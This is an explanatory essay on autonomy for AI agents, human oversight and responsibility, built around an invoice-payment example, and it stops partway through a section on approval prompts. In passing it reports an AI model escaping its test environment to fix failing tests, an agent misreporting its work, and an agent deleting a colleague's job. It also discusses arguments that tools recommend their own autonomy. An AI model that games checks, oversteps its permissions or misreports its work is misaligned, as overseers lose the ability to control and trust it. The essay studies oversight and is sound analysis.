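# Autonomy for highly capable machines, and whether human responsibility and legal limits can control them

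## What autonomy, oversight and responsibility mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or making payments. Companies want agents because they can finish a job without a person at every step. Lawmakers and scholars worry about jobs that go wrong, and have responded with rules that involve a person in the decision or hold a person responsible for the result. Such rules are easiest to defend when the person knows the work at least as well as the machine. It is much less clear how well they work when the machine is faster and more skilled than the person responsible for it. The terms used to discuss this question, such as autonomy, oversight and responsibility, each have several meanings.

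A company that receives a few hundred invoices a week might buy software that reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and delivery note, and drafts a payment. A clerk reviews each draft and decides whether to send the money. At this stage the software is a tool AI, meaning that it gives answers or plans and leaves every action to a person. Later the company connects the software to its bank account but requires the clerk to approve each payment. A year after that, it drops the requirement, and the software pays suppliers as their invoices arrive while a manager watches a list of outgoing payments and can stop any that look wrong.

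Commercial products already work much like this. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the maker of the Claude models, describes an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. The agent has four parts: the model, which supplies the skill; a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, which might forbid any submission without the user's confirmation; the tools, such as the expense software; and the environment, meaning the product it runs in and the files and systems it can reach. For each action, users can choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The invoice company could have used the same model throughout. It changed the tools once and the harness once, and those two changes produced a very different arrangement.

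### Capability and autonomy

Capability is how well a system performs a task, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as something developers choose separately from capability. In their examples, a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a fairly weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction from the perspective of the organisation that uses the agent. Its scale grades what a system is authorised to do, and ties each grade to how much accountability the organisation will accept.

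Researchers often blur the line between capability and autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. One scale it describes, adapted from the levels of driving automation, grades autonomy by how many tasks a system can do without help. Capability is relevant because it affects how much autonomy a system should have. For example, it would be unwise to let software pay suppliers unsupervised if it misread every fifth invoice. But good performance only makes it reasonable to give a system more autonomy, and does not in itself make the system more autonomous.

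Some usage data point the same way. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before handing back to the user. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at new model releases that one would expect if autonomy depended only on model capability. Anthropic suggests that the causes may include users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only the longest stretches in one product, and a longer stretch may just mean a bigger task.

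A system can have autonomy in working, meaning that it decides how to reach a result, and autonomy in acting, meaning that it may change things in the world without asking. Suppose the invoice software, while it still only drafts, works out for itself which records to search and which discrepancies to pursue. It has a lot of autonomy in working but none in acting. A bank's standing order has only autonomy in acting, because it follows a fixed script but moves money every month without asking anyone.

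Autonomy in acting usually matters more for questions of responsibility. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, recounts that the International Committee of the Red Cross took this view of weapons. Its concern was autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, not in steering. The equivalent functions for the invoice agent would be sending money and changing a supplier's bank details. It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. *Separating Capability from Permission* contrasts an agent that commits changes to a code repository, which people can reverse, with one that sends irreversible commands to an industrial chemical process. A payment is fairly easy to recover from an honest supplier, but often not from a thief.

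### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues sort agents into levels by what the user still has to do. To show that the levels don't depend on the agent's skill, they imagine one research agent with a fixed model, tools and environment, give it the same request five times, and change only the user's role. The same exercise can be applied to the invoice agent.

| Level and role | What the invoice agent does | What the person does |
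|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Looks up an order or drafts a payment when the clerk calls on it | Plans the work, decides every step and sends the money |
| 2. Collaborator | Matches the routine invoices while the clerk handles disputed ones | Shares the work, edits the agent's part and can take it over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and processes the whole batch, and checks with the clerk on matters such as whether a price rise was expected | Gives guidance, asks for changes and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over directly |
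| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password or a payment that needs sign-off | Supplies what is missing, and says yes or no |
| 5. Observer | Pays every invoice and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the whole agent off |

The names describe the person's role. An older scale that Lassiter and Bent also reproduce names the machine's role instead, so the "consultant" in that scale is the AI, not the person.

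The drafting tool makes the clerk an operator. The version that needs approval for each payment makes the clerk an approver, provided the agent handles everything else alone, since agents at lower levels also ask for approval, among many other things. The last version fits less neatly, because the manager can cancel one suspicious payment and let the rest go through, while an observer in this scheme can only shut the agent down. The difference is large in a busy accounts department, where shutting down the agent to block one fraudulent payment would stop all the others too.

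Real products move between levels. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five roles to 30 widely used agents, relying on public documents and correspondence with the developers rather than their own tests. They placed ChatGPT Agent anywhere from level 2 to level 4. Their findings on business platforms bear directly on the invoice case. Staff building an agent on such a platform work closely with the software, at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email, with nobody involved while it works. The researchers found a documented way for the user to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products. For four that could run autonomously, they found no documented stop option. The index describes products as they stood at the end of 2025, so individual entries may have changed.

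### Oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. By the paper's standard, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a manager who opens every alert but never prevents a bad payment isn't overseeing the system effectively.

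The definition separates doing the task from overseeing it. The clerk who settles a disputed invoice alongside the agent is doing the task, while the manager who watches for bad payments is the overseer, the person assigned to watch, approve or override the system. Oversight can also happen at different speeds. The manager can stop a payment immediately, a developer can notice over a month that the agent keeps misreading one supplier's invoices and retrain it, and a compliance officer can force changes when the company is breaking its legal or contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs all three.

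A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve an action before the system takes it, and a human on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses both terms in the scale of "action autonomy" associated with its working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). The lowest level of the scale covers systems that only make recommendations, and the highest covers systems that act with no human involvement. The invoice company started at the lowest level and moved up two levels, to a human on the loop.

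Writers use "human in the loop" more loosely than this, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains why. In aviation, the person in the loop is there to prevent accidental harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, the person is there to authorise the consequential act, and in machine learning, to supply feedback and labels that improve the system. A clerk who clicks "approve" may be doing all three without knowing it. The meaning of "autonomous" varies too. Under the US Department of Defense directive that Chesterman quotes, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator can override it. By that test, the invoice agent became autonomous when the company dropped the approval rule, whether or not a manager was watching.

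A responsibility interface is the point at which an identified person sees, approves, stops or answers for what a machine does. Examples are the clerk's approval button, the manager's list of payments and a signature in the audit file, although the signature can't stop anything. The definition requires an identified person because the "user" in the scheme of Feng and colleagues may be another AI agent. An invoice agent could therefore have an approver at level 4 with no person involved in the payment.

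### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a fraudster writes to the company, posing as a long-standing supplier, and gives new bank details. A clerk forwards the letter to the agent in good faith. The agent updates its records and sends €40,000 to the fraudster. The real supplier, still unpaid, has to borrow money to cover wages. The question of who is responsible has at least four answers, depending on what the speaker means by "responsible".

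Responsibility may mean having caused the harm. The fraudster caused the loss, but the clerk and the agent also contributed, by forwarding the letter and making the payment. Responsibility may also mean being to blame, which takes more than causing harm. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests language models against psychological theories of how people assign blame. In its account, responsibility requires some causal involvement, and then depends on factors such as whether the person acted freely and could have foreseen the outcome. Blame is decided after that, once any justifications and excuses have been considered. The clerk who forwarded a convincing letter helped cause the loss but may deserve no blame. The manager sent nothing, but if it was the manager's job to watch the payments and nobody was watching, the failure to prevent the loss can count against the manager.

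How much a person must have known to be held responsible depends on the standard. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts models of responsibility based on intention with models based on negligence. Intention-based models require a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts, so they clear the clerk, who didn't know the letter was forged. Negligence-based models require only that the person caused reasonably foreseeable damage. A change of bank details arriving by letter is a well-known warning sign, so under these models the clerk, or whoever set up the agent to accept such letters, might be responsible.

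Someone may also owe compensation, which lawyers call liability. If the contract makes the company cover the cost of late payment, the company owes the supplier even if every employee behaved sensibly. In other cases, an employee may be clearly at fault but the employer pays the compensation.

The finance director who approved the use of the agent was on holiday that week and never saw the letter, but may still have to explain to the auditors why the company let software change bank details. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this duty to give reasons for one's actions "answerability" and distinguishes it from blame. The director might offer a justification, that the checks were sound and the decision was right at the time, in which case there was no fault. Or the director might offer an excuse, which admits a fault but still blocks blame. For example, the agent should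 have required a phone call to the supplier, but the vendor had given a written assurance that it did. The director can be blamed only if they can offer neither a justification nor an excuse.

### Being responsible without being in control

A person can be responsible in any of these senses without having been able to change what happened. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough power and reaction time to deal with whatever gets in the way. The manager has such a loop when 40 payments go out over a working day, but not when the agent sends 300 in a minute at three in the morning, even though the form still names the manager as responsible.

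The first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car shows that a person assigned to oversee a machine may be unable or unready to intervene. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chesterman, citing the preliminary accident report, writes that the car's sensors had detected her and that 1.3 seconds before impact its software determined that emergency braking was needed. That braking function was off, to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior". Uber had hired a safety driver to intervene from the wheel, but the system had no means of alerting her. Police concluded that the driver had most likely been watching a television show for the previous twenty minutes. She reached for the wheel just before the collision and braked about a second later, after the car had hit Herzberg.

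There is a fair case for blaming the driver, whose job was to watch the road. But the system's design gave her little control, because it did not warn her and the automatic braking that might have helped was off. Gaube and colleagues consider this kind of arrangement, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the agency to do so, the most serious failure of oversight because it creates an illusion of control. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen or controlled a harm.

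Losing control of single actions need not mean losing control altogether, though. Chin and colleagues treat control as always relative to who has it and at what level. The manager at the invoice company may be unable to catch any particular payment in time, but the company still controls its payments overall and reliably pays its suppliers, because it caps the amounts, reconciles the accounts every night and recovers mistaken payments.

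A person or firm can also have control without the matching responsibility. The firm that built the invoice agent may have decided how closely a letter must match the supplier's record before the agent accepts new bank details. That decision would affect every later payment, but the firm's contract leaves the losses with the customer. Staufer and colleagues observe that the deployed agent on such platforms is a joint product of the platform and its customers. The platform can't anticipate every way customers will use the agent, and customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

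## Why capable systems are given autonomy

The invoice company loosened its controls in two steps, each for an ordinary business reason. Connecting the software to the bank saved the clerk from typing in payments. Dropping the approval rule meant suppliers no longer had to wait for the clerk to approve payments. Some writers expect reasons like these to lead to autonomy almost everywhere, because limiting a highly capable system to advice wastes much of its ability. Others think people can get most of the benefit while still taking the actions themselves. The disagreement goes back at least to 1960, when the most impressive learning machines played checkers.

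### Speed and obedience

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the belief, common at the time, that people can always step in and change what a machine does because nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that studied records of past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it.

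Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried about how long that would take. A machine can finish its task well before anyone works out what it was doing, and by then criticism is too late to prevent the damage. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall.

An off switch is only useful if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener compared not knowing this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles may be healthy but the patient can't stand because the body no longer senses its own position. He also imagined a bottle factory set to maximise production, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The danger depends on how much damage a machine can do before someone notices, so even a slow machine can be dangerous. Reconciling the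 accounts every night is quick enough for an agent that sends 40 payments a day and much too slow for one that sends 300 a minute.

Wiener's other argument was about obedience. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to help and also subservient, but he wrote that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His example was a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman. He supposed that the slave must often have ended up directing the master, which need not involve rebellion. This could happen, for example, if the master still gave the orders but relied on the slave to tell him what to order. If so, the problem would affect software that only advises as much as software that acts.

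Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist who had written a checkers program at IBM, disagreed with Wiener in the same journal four months later. In a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he wrote that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Even if Samuel was right, this would not refute Wiener's argument about speed, because a machine without a will can still do harm by following instructions, as the bottle factory does when it ruins its owner.

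Wiener warned that if people can't effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Later writers made the case for building autonomous machines.

### A machine that only advises

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known proposal for avoiding the danger, which was to build tool AI. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing a charity that hoped to make extremely capable AI safe by giving it the right goals. He thought that even a very careful attempt to do this would probably end in catastrophe. His model for tool AI was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

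He set out the contrast between a tool and an agent in two steps. First, both calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. Then the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the recommended action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries out the action. For the invoice software, P might be the money saved through early-payment discounts, and D the unpaid invoices and the bank balance. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report.

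*Tools versus agents*, a post on this proposal, describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a person reading the list would reject the first. But this protection only works if the harm is obvious from the summary, and it might not be for a plan to restructure a company's debts.

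Karnofsky considered the objection that a tool must act to collect data. He answered that it could work from the data it has and recommend collecting more, and that people could stop reviewing particular data-collection steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. The invoice company followed the same process with payments. He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that security measures should be used to stop them. This is a reasonable view of what people should do, but it does little to show that they would resist the temptation to build agents.

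Holden Karnofsky expected very capable AI to normally take the form of tools, which suggest actions but don't carry them out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, disagreed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. A later post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, summarises two of his points, that a tool AI would be hard to build and that it wasn't obviously how developers would or should build general AI. Events have favoured Yudkowsky on the forecast, since the leading companies now build and sell agents. But Karnofsky was largely right that choosing an action can be separated from carrying it out, since users of some current products can set the same model to act freely or to ask first.

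### The cost of waiting for a person

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by an independent researcher who writes as Gwern, makes the fullest argument that agents will displace tools. Part of the argument is that customers want results, and advice is only a substitute. A driver wants to be at the destination rather than to have directions, and a trader would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which stock to buy for the next few microseconds.

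Another part of the argument is about speed and relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that says speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person overseeing a trading algorithm accounts for half the time each decision takes, improving the algorithm can never make decisions more than twice as fast.

The effect is large even if the person's share of the process starts out small. Suppose an hour-long job consists of 54 minutes of machine time and 6 minutes of human review. If review takes a fraction r of the original time (here 0.1) and the machine becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s) times faster.

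| Machine speed | Time for the whole job | Overall gain | Share of time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 minutes | 1 | 10% |
| 2 times faster | 33 minutes | 1.8-fold | 18% |
| 10 times faster | 11.4 minutes | 5.3-fold | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 6.5 minutes | 9.2-fold | 92% |
| Instant | 6 minutes | 10-fold | 100% |

If human review takes up a tenth of the time a job needs, no machine can make the job more than ten times faster while the review stays as it is. As machines speed up the rest of the work, the review becomes the main delay, even though it takes no longer than before. Better machines therefore increase the pressure to remove the reviewer, even if the review is as useful as ever.

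The calculation covers one job from start to finish. A company with many jobs can let the machine start the next one while a person reviews the previous one, so each reviewer can review ten such jobs an hour. The company can also hire more reviewers, which increases the number of finished jobs but doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them.

Human review also gets expensive. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions an hour and each needs 30 seconds of review. That is about 16.7 hours of reviewing for every hour the agent runs, so the company needs 17 reviewers. They would be busy 98% of the time with no breaks, and any burst of activity would create a queue. If the agent ran day and night, the company would have to fill 51 eight-hour shifts a day. Gwern points out that the US Air Force has found it very difficult to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

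Whether the reviews are worth the expense depends on what they prevent. If reviewers cost €25 an hour, a 30-second review costs about 21 cents. Suppose one payment in 100,000 is fraudulent and loses €40,000, an average loss of 40 cents per payment. If reviewers catch half of the frauds, they save 20 cents per payment, so the company roughly breaks even. For an agent that only searches files, 21 cents would be far too much to spend on reviewing each search.

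The company could use one reviewer instead of 17 by sending only the riskiest 5% of actions to a person. That leaves 100 actions an hour, which take 50 minutes to review. This keeps most of the protection if most of the frauds are in that 5%. All these calculations depend on a person being able to judge an action properly in 30 seconds and continuing to try, which is doubtful given how readily users of coding agents switch on automatic approval.

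Removing people creates its own problems. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered a disastrous software failure. He argues that a high-speed trading firm could not stay profitable with many people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, it can be hard to find the fault before the losses mount. Wiener had described a very similar problem.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose the invoice software has to find the amount, somewhere between zero and €10,000, above which the manager queries an invoice. If it learns from randomly chosen past invoices, it might need around a hundred examples to locate the threshold to within about €100. If it can choose which amounts to ask about, it can start at €5,000 and halve the range with each answer, so seven questions are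 enough. Gwern cites a 2010 survey by Settles for the general result. In a simple problem like this one, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε for random examples, but only to log(1/ε) for well-chosen ones.

The same applies to choosing how long to work on a problem and which experiments to run. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in those records. Gwern also imagines a robot arm learning to grip. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that only studied the collection would have nothing to learn from. A program that could try movements and build on the ones that worked would make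 progress.

These examples are good evidence for autonomy in working but weaker evidence for autonomy in acting. AlphaGo's self-play happened inside computers, and the invoice software only needs to ask the manager questions. The robot arm has to move, but it can practise in a laboratory. A developer can also let a system learn by acting and then sell a version that needs approval for every action.

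Gwern acknowledges drawbacks, including that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. He also admits he was surprised by how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate an agent after training only to predict text from a fixed collection, so a system can evidently learn a lot without choosing its own data.

An agent can always act as a tool by reporting and doing nothing else, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from its exploration.

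This argument compares only the best that each kind of system could do. A company must also consider mistakes, and software that can move money can make mistakes that software that only writes reports can't. Companies limit clerks' signing authority even though a clerk with unlimited authority can do everything that a clerk with a €1,000 limit can do.

### Plans that recommend more autonomy

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend becoming an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the person has. For almost any goal, then, a very good plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this openly or as a side effect, or it might just lead people to consult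 the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

The invoice company might ask its drafting software for the cheapest way to pay every supplier on time. An accurate answer, and possibly good advice, could be to connect the software to the bank and stop waiting for the clerk. The software could produce this answer without any desire for freedom, simply because waiting takes time and money.

One reader of the post objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop wouldn't turn itself into an agent that never stops. Another participant replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't rule out a plan that creates an agent. Someone also pointed out that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give directions to Timbuktu. But Google Maps only compares routes, not changes to its own permissions. Armstrong's argument applies to systems whose options include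 such changes, such as a general-purpose language model asked how to reorganise an accounts department.

One commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Such small steps seem the more likely route to autonomy today. The invoice company took them without any recommendation from the software.

### An estimate of the economic stakes

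Tobias Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, tried to estimate what an economy would lose by keeping AI as a tool. The study, from the research organisation RAND, compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI can do people's work without supervision, at least as well as they can. It can also be copied.

Both economies produce output according to a standard formula:

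Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Here Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and L is labour. L counts only human workers in Tool World, but in Agent World it also includes AI agents, each doing the work of 1 to 10 people. The number of agents grows with the computing hardware that the economy buys. Research raises A. Tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, whereas agents do research themselves, each doing the work of 1 to 20 people.

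Nobody knows the right values for most of the model's AI parameters, so Sytsma ran it 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World, just above the 1.8% in a version with no AI, and 5.8% in Agent World. The mean gap between Tool World and Agent World was 3.8 percentage points, higher than the median of 2.6 because some runs had explosive growth. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly a tenth of a point on average, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

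The study is less consistent about the size of the two economies in 2045. It variously gives Agent World's GDP as three times, 3.55 times, 3.6 times and nearly four times that of Tool World. Some of this is rounding, but all of these figures make the typical gap look larger than it is. Growth of 5.8% a year rather than 2.0% would make an economy about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and the median growth rates would make it about 1.7 times as large. The average is much higher because Agent World becomes several orders of magnitude larger in a few runs.

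The model's assumptions matter more than its exact figures. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, so that agents work reliably for human ends, and that the economy adjusts without mass unemployment or political backlash. The model also treats AI and human labour as perfect substitutes. It defines Tool World as an economy limited by the size of the human population, and Agent World as one without that limit. Sytsma acknowledges that this makes Agent World's faster growth unsurprising. The model estimates how large the advantage might be if the premise is true, but it isn't evidence for the premise.

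Another problem with using the result to argue for autonomy is that the comparison changes capability and autonomy at the same time. Agent World represents the arrival of general AI at or above human level, while Tool World represents a collection of narrower systems. In the model, even the best tool less than doubles a researcher's output. A system that could do months of expert research and then wait for a person to approve the next step would fit neither world.

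Sytsma also calculated that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative includes a chance of human extinction, although the estimate counts only losses up to 2045. A government could use this result to support caution. But the model could also give a company a reason to hurry, because it values agents being able to start copying themselves one year earlier at about 60% of a year's GDP.

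### Autonomy as a design choice

None of these arguments shows that a capable system must have autonomy, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* rejects the idea that it must. The paper treats agency and autonomy as separate things that designers can control. Agency is the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on the system's tools, while autonomy is how far the system operates without human involvement. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but regularly asks for guidance has high agency and low autonomy. The invoice company could keep its software from paying fraudsters by withholding the bank connection, which would reduce its agency, or by requiring approval, which would reduce its autonomy.

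Feng and colleagues also suggest that researchers add to the pressure for autonomy by how they test agents. Most benchmarks measure how accurately an agent completes a task alone, which encourages developers to build agents that work alone. An agent would get little credit for pausing to ask a sensible question. Researchers could reduce this part of the pressure by changing the tests.

Others doubt that designers have this much control. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that engineers can't make AI systems docile just by wanting them to be, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven and agentic. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The page also says that companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want it.

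These positions conflict less than they seem to. A company can decide what permissions to give a model, but it can't be sure that training has produced a model that will respect them. If the invoice software has the bank password and an instruction to ask before paying, the company can only hope that the model follows the instruction. If the bank rejects any payment without the clerk's signature, the approval rule doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, and the company has a real choice about how much autonomy to allow.

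Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, thinks people should choose tools. In Sytsma's summary, he believes controllable tools can bring transformative advances in health care, climate and development without the existential risks of unbounded general AI. This could be true even if tools were less profitable than agents, as long as they were good enough to deliver those advances. In a 2019 report linked from Gwern's essay, Eric Drexler goes further and argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. His prediction has not held up very well so far, since companies have put so much effort into general-purpose agents.

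### Results that people can check without trusting the system

The strongest recent evidence for Tegmark's side comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, in about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. In the final stages Claude went far beyond him, and he doesn't yet understand all of the proof. James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, noted that no human fully understands it yet, as International Business Times reports in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

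The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. At 30 seconds a line, one person would need about 70 years of full-time work to read it. Waiting for someone to do so would have made the proof unusable, but the Lean community certified it the next day.

*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains how mathematicians can accept a result from Claude without trusting Claude at all. A small piece of code called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic logical axioms. Unlike Claude, the kernel applies fixed rules and makes no statistical guesses. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

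They still have to know what it has proved, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless. International Business Times reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The statement is short enough for people to check carefully, so in effect they have to review a short definition instead of 17 million lines.

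Claude had a great deal of autonomy in how it worked but needed little autonomy to act, because it only produced a set of files, and other people decided whether to believe or use them. Anthropic describes a similar earlier episode in which Claude was asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis. It didn't succeed, but the work led to a different new result as a by-product. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check this result, and two of the company's mathematicians did.

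Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI that was told to prove the same hypothesis, the Riemann hypothesis, and converted the solar system into computing hardware to help it do so. Bostrom's example shows that a system given autonomy to work on a hard problem might also act on its own to acquire the resources it needs. The real proof shows that a system can solve the problem without permission to acquire resources on its own.

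Most jobs, however, have no equivalent of the kernel that checks a mathematical proof. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can verify that a wedding plan is correct. Software can partly check the invoice company's work. It can confirm that an invoice matches its purchase order and that the bank details match the supplier's record, but it can't prove that a letter announcing new bank details is genuine.

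### More profitable with autonomy, or useless without it

Autonomy often makes a highly capable machine more profitable, but there are far fewer tasks for which the machine is worth little without it. People who claim that such a machine is useful only if it may act without asking are confusing the two. A practical test is to estimate how much of the machine's value remains if a person has to approve each action.

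Competition explains almost none of the need for speed in emergency braking. The Uber car's software determined 1.3 seconds before the collision that it needed to brake, which was too little time for any approval process. In high-speed trading, by contrast, a firm that waits half a second loses because its rivals don't wait. If every firm had to wait equally long, none would be at a disadvantage, although the market as a whole would be slower.

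Paying invoices is different again, because it can wait for a human check. If a supplier allows 30 days, a check that takes until the next morning costs the company some wages and perhaps an early-payment discount, and the software still does nearly all of the work. Review also adds little delay in one of Gwern's own examples of a tool, a system that predicts which chemical structures might make useful drugs while doctors run the trials. If the trials take five years, a week spent reviewing the list of candidates adds about 0.4% to the total. Here Amdahl's law supports keeping the review, because the trials take most of the time and removing the review would barely speed anything up.

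Even a modest advantage can matter if competitors take it. A payments company that spends 21 cents reviewing each transaction may lose customers to one that spends nothing, at least until the second has an expensive accident. Gwern therefore calls reliance on tools an unstable equilibrium, though he accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move away from them. A national rule requiring firms to review transactions would remove the competitive disadvantage of reviewing but not the expense, and it wouldn't bind firms abroad. Sytsma's model leaves out competition between countries, but he notes that if one country embraced agents and another did not, the first could grow far faster. Governments considering such a rule would have to weigh the risk of falling behind.

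## How well people review what agents ask to do

The estimate that reviewing payments roughly pays for itself depends on a clerk judging each payment in 30 seconds and catching half of the frauds. Researchers have recently measured how well people do similar work, mostly with software developers, whose coding agents may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Most of the catch rates they found are below half. This is partly because reviewers are inattentive, but also because the requests often leave out information that a careful reviewer would need.

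### What an approval request contains

Suppose the invoice agent must ask the clerk before changing a supplier's bank details. The request might just read "Run update_supplier 4471?", or it might show the old and new account numbers next to the letter that announced the change. Both requests are for the same action, but the clerk has little chance of spotting a fraud from the first.

Coding agents mostly use the less helpful kind of approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Users learn much more from a plan or a "diff", which shows the lines of a file before and after a change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises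 whatever the script contains. Of the 290 incident reports in that study, 31 involved prompts that didn't make the effects clear, and 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval.

A reviewer can understand a command without knowing whether the user wanted it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. A person reading that delete command would see exactly what it did, but to refuse it, they would also have to know who owned the job.

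People reviewing an agent's work often depend on the agent's own account of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One employee read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, although the cart held only two.

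The clerk can usually answer yes, no or always. A yes approves one action, while "always" also approves future actions the clerk hasn't seen, which can include far more than the clerk meant to allow. For example, a rule that lets a coding agent run any Python script lets it do almost anything, because the agent can write the script itself.

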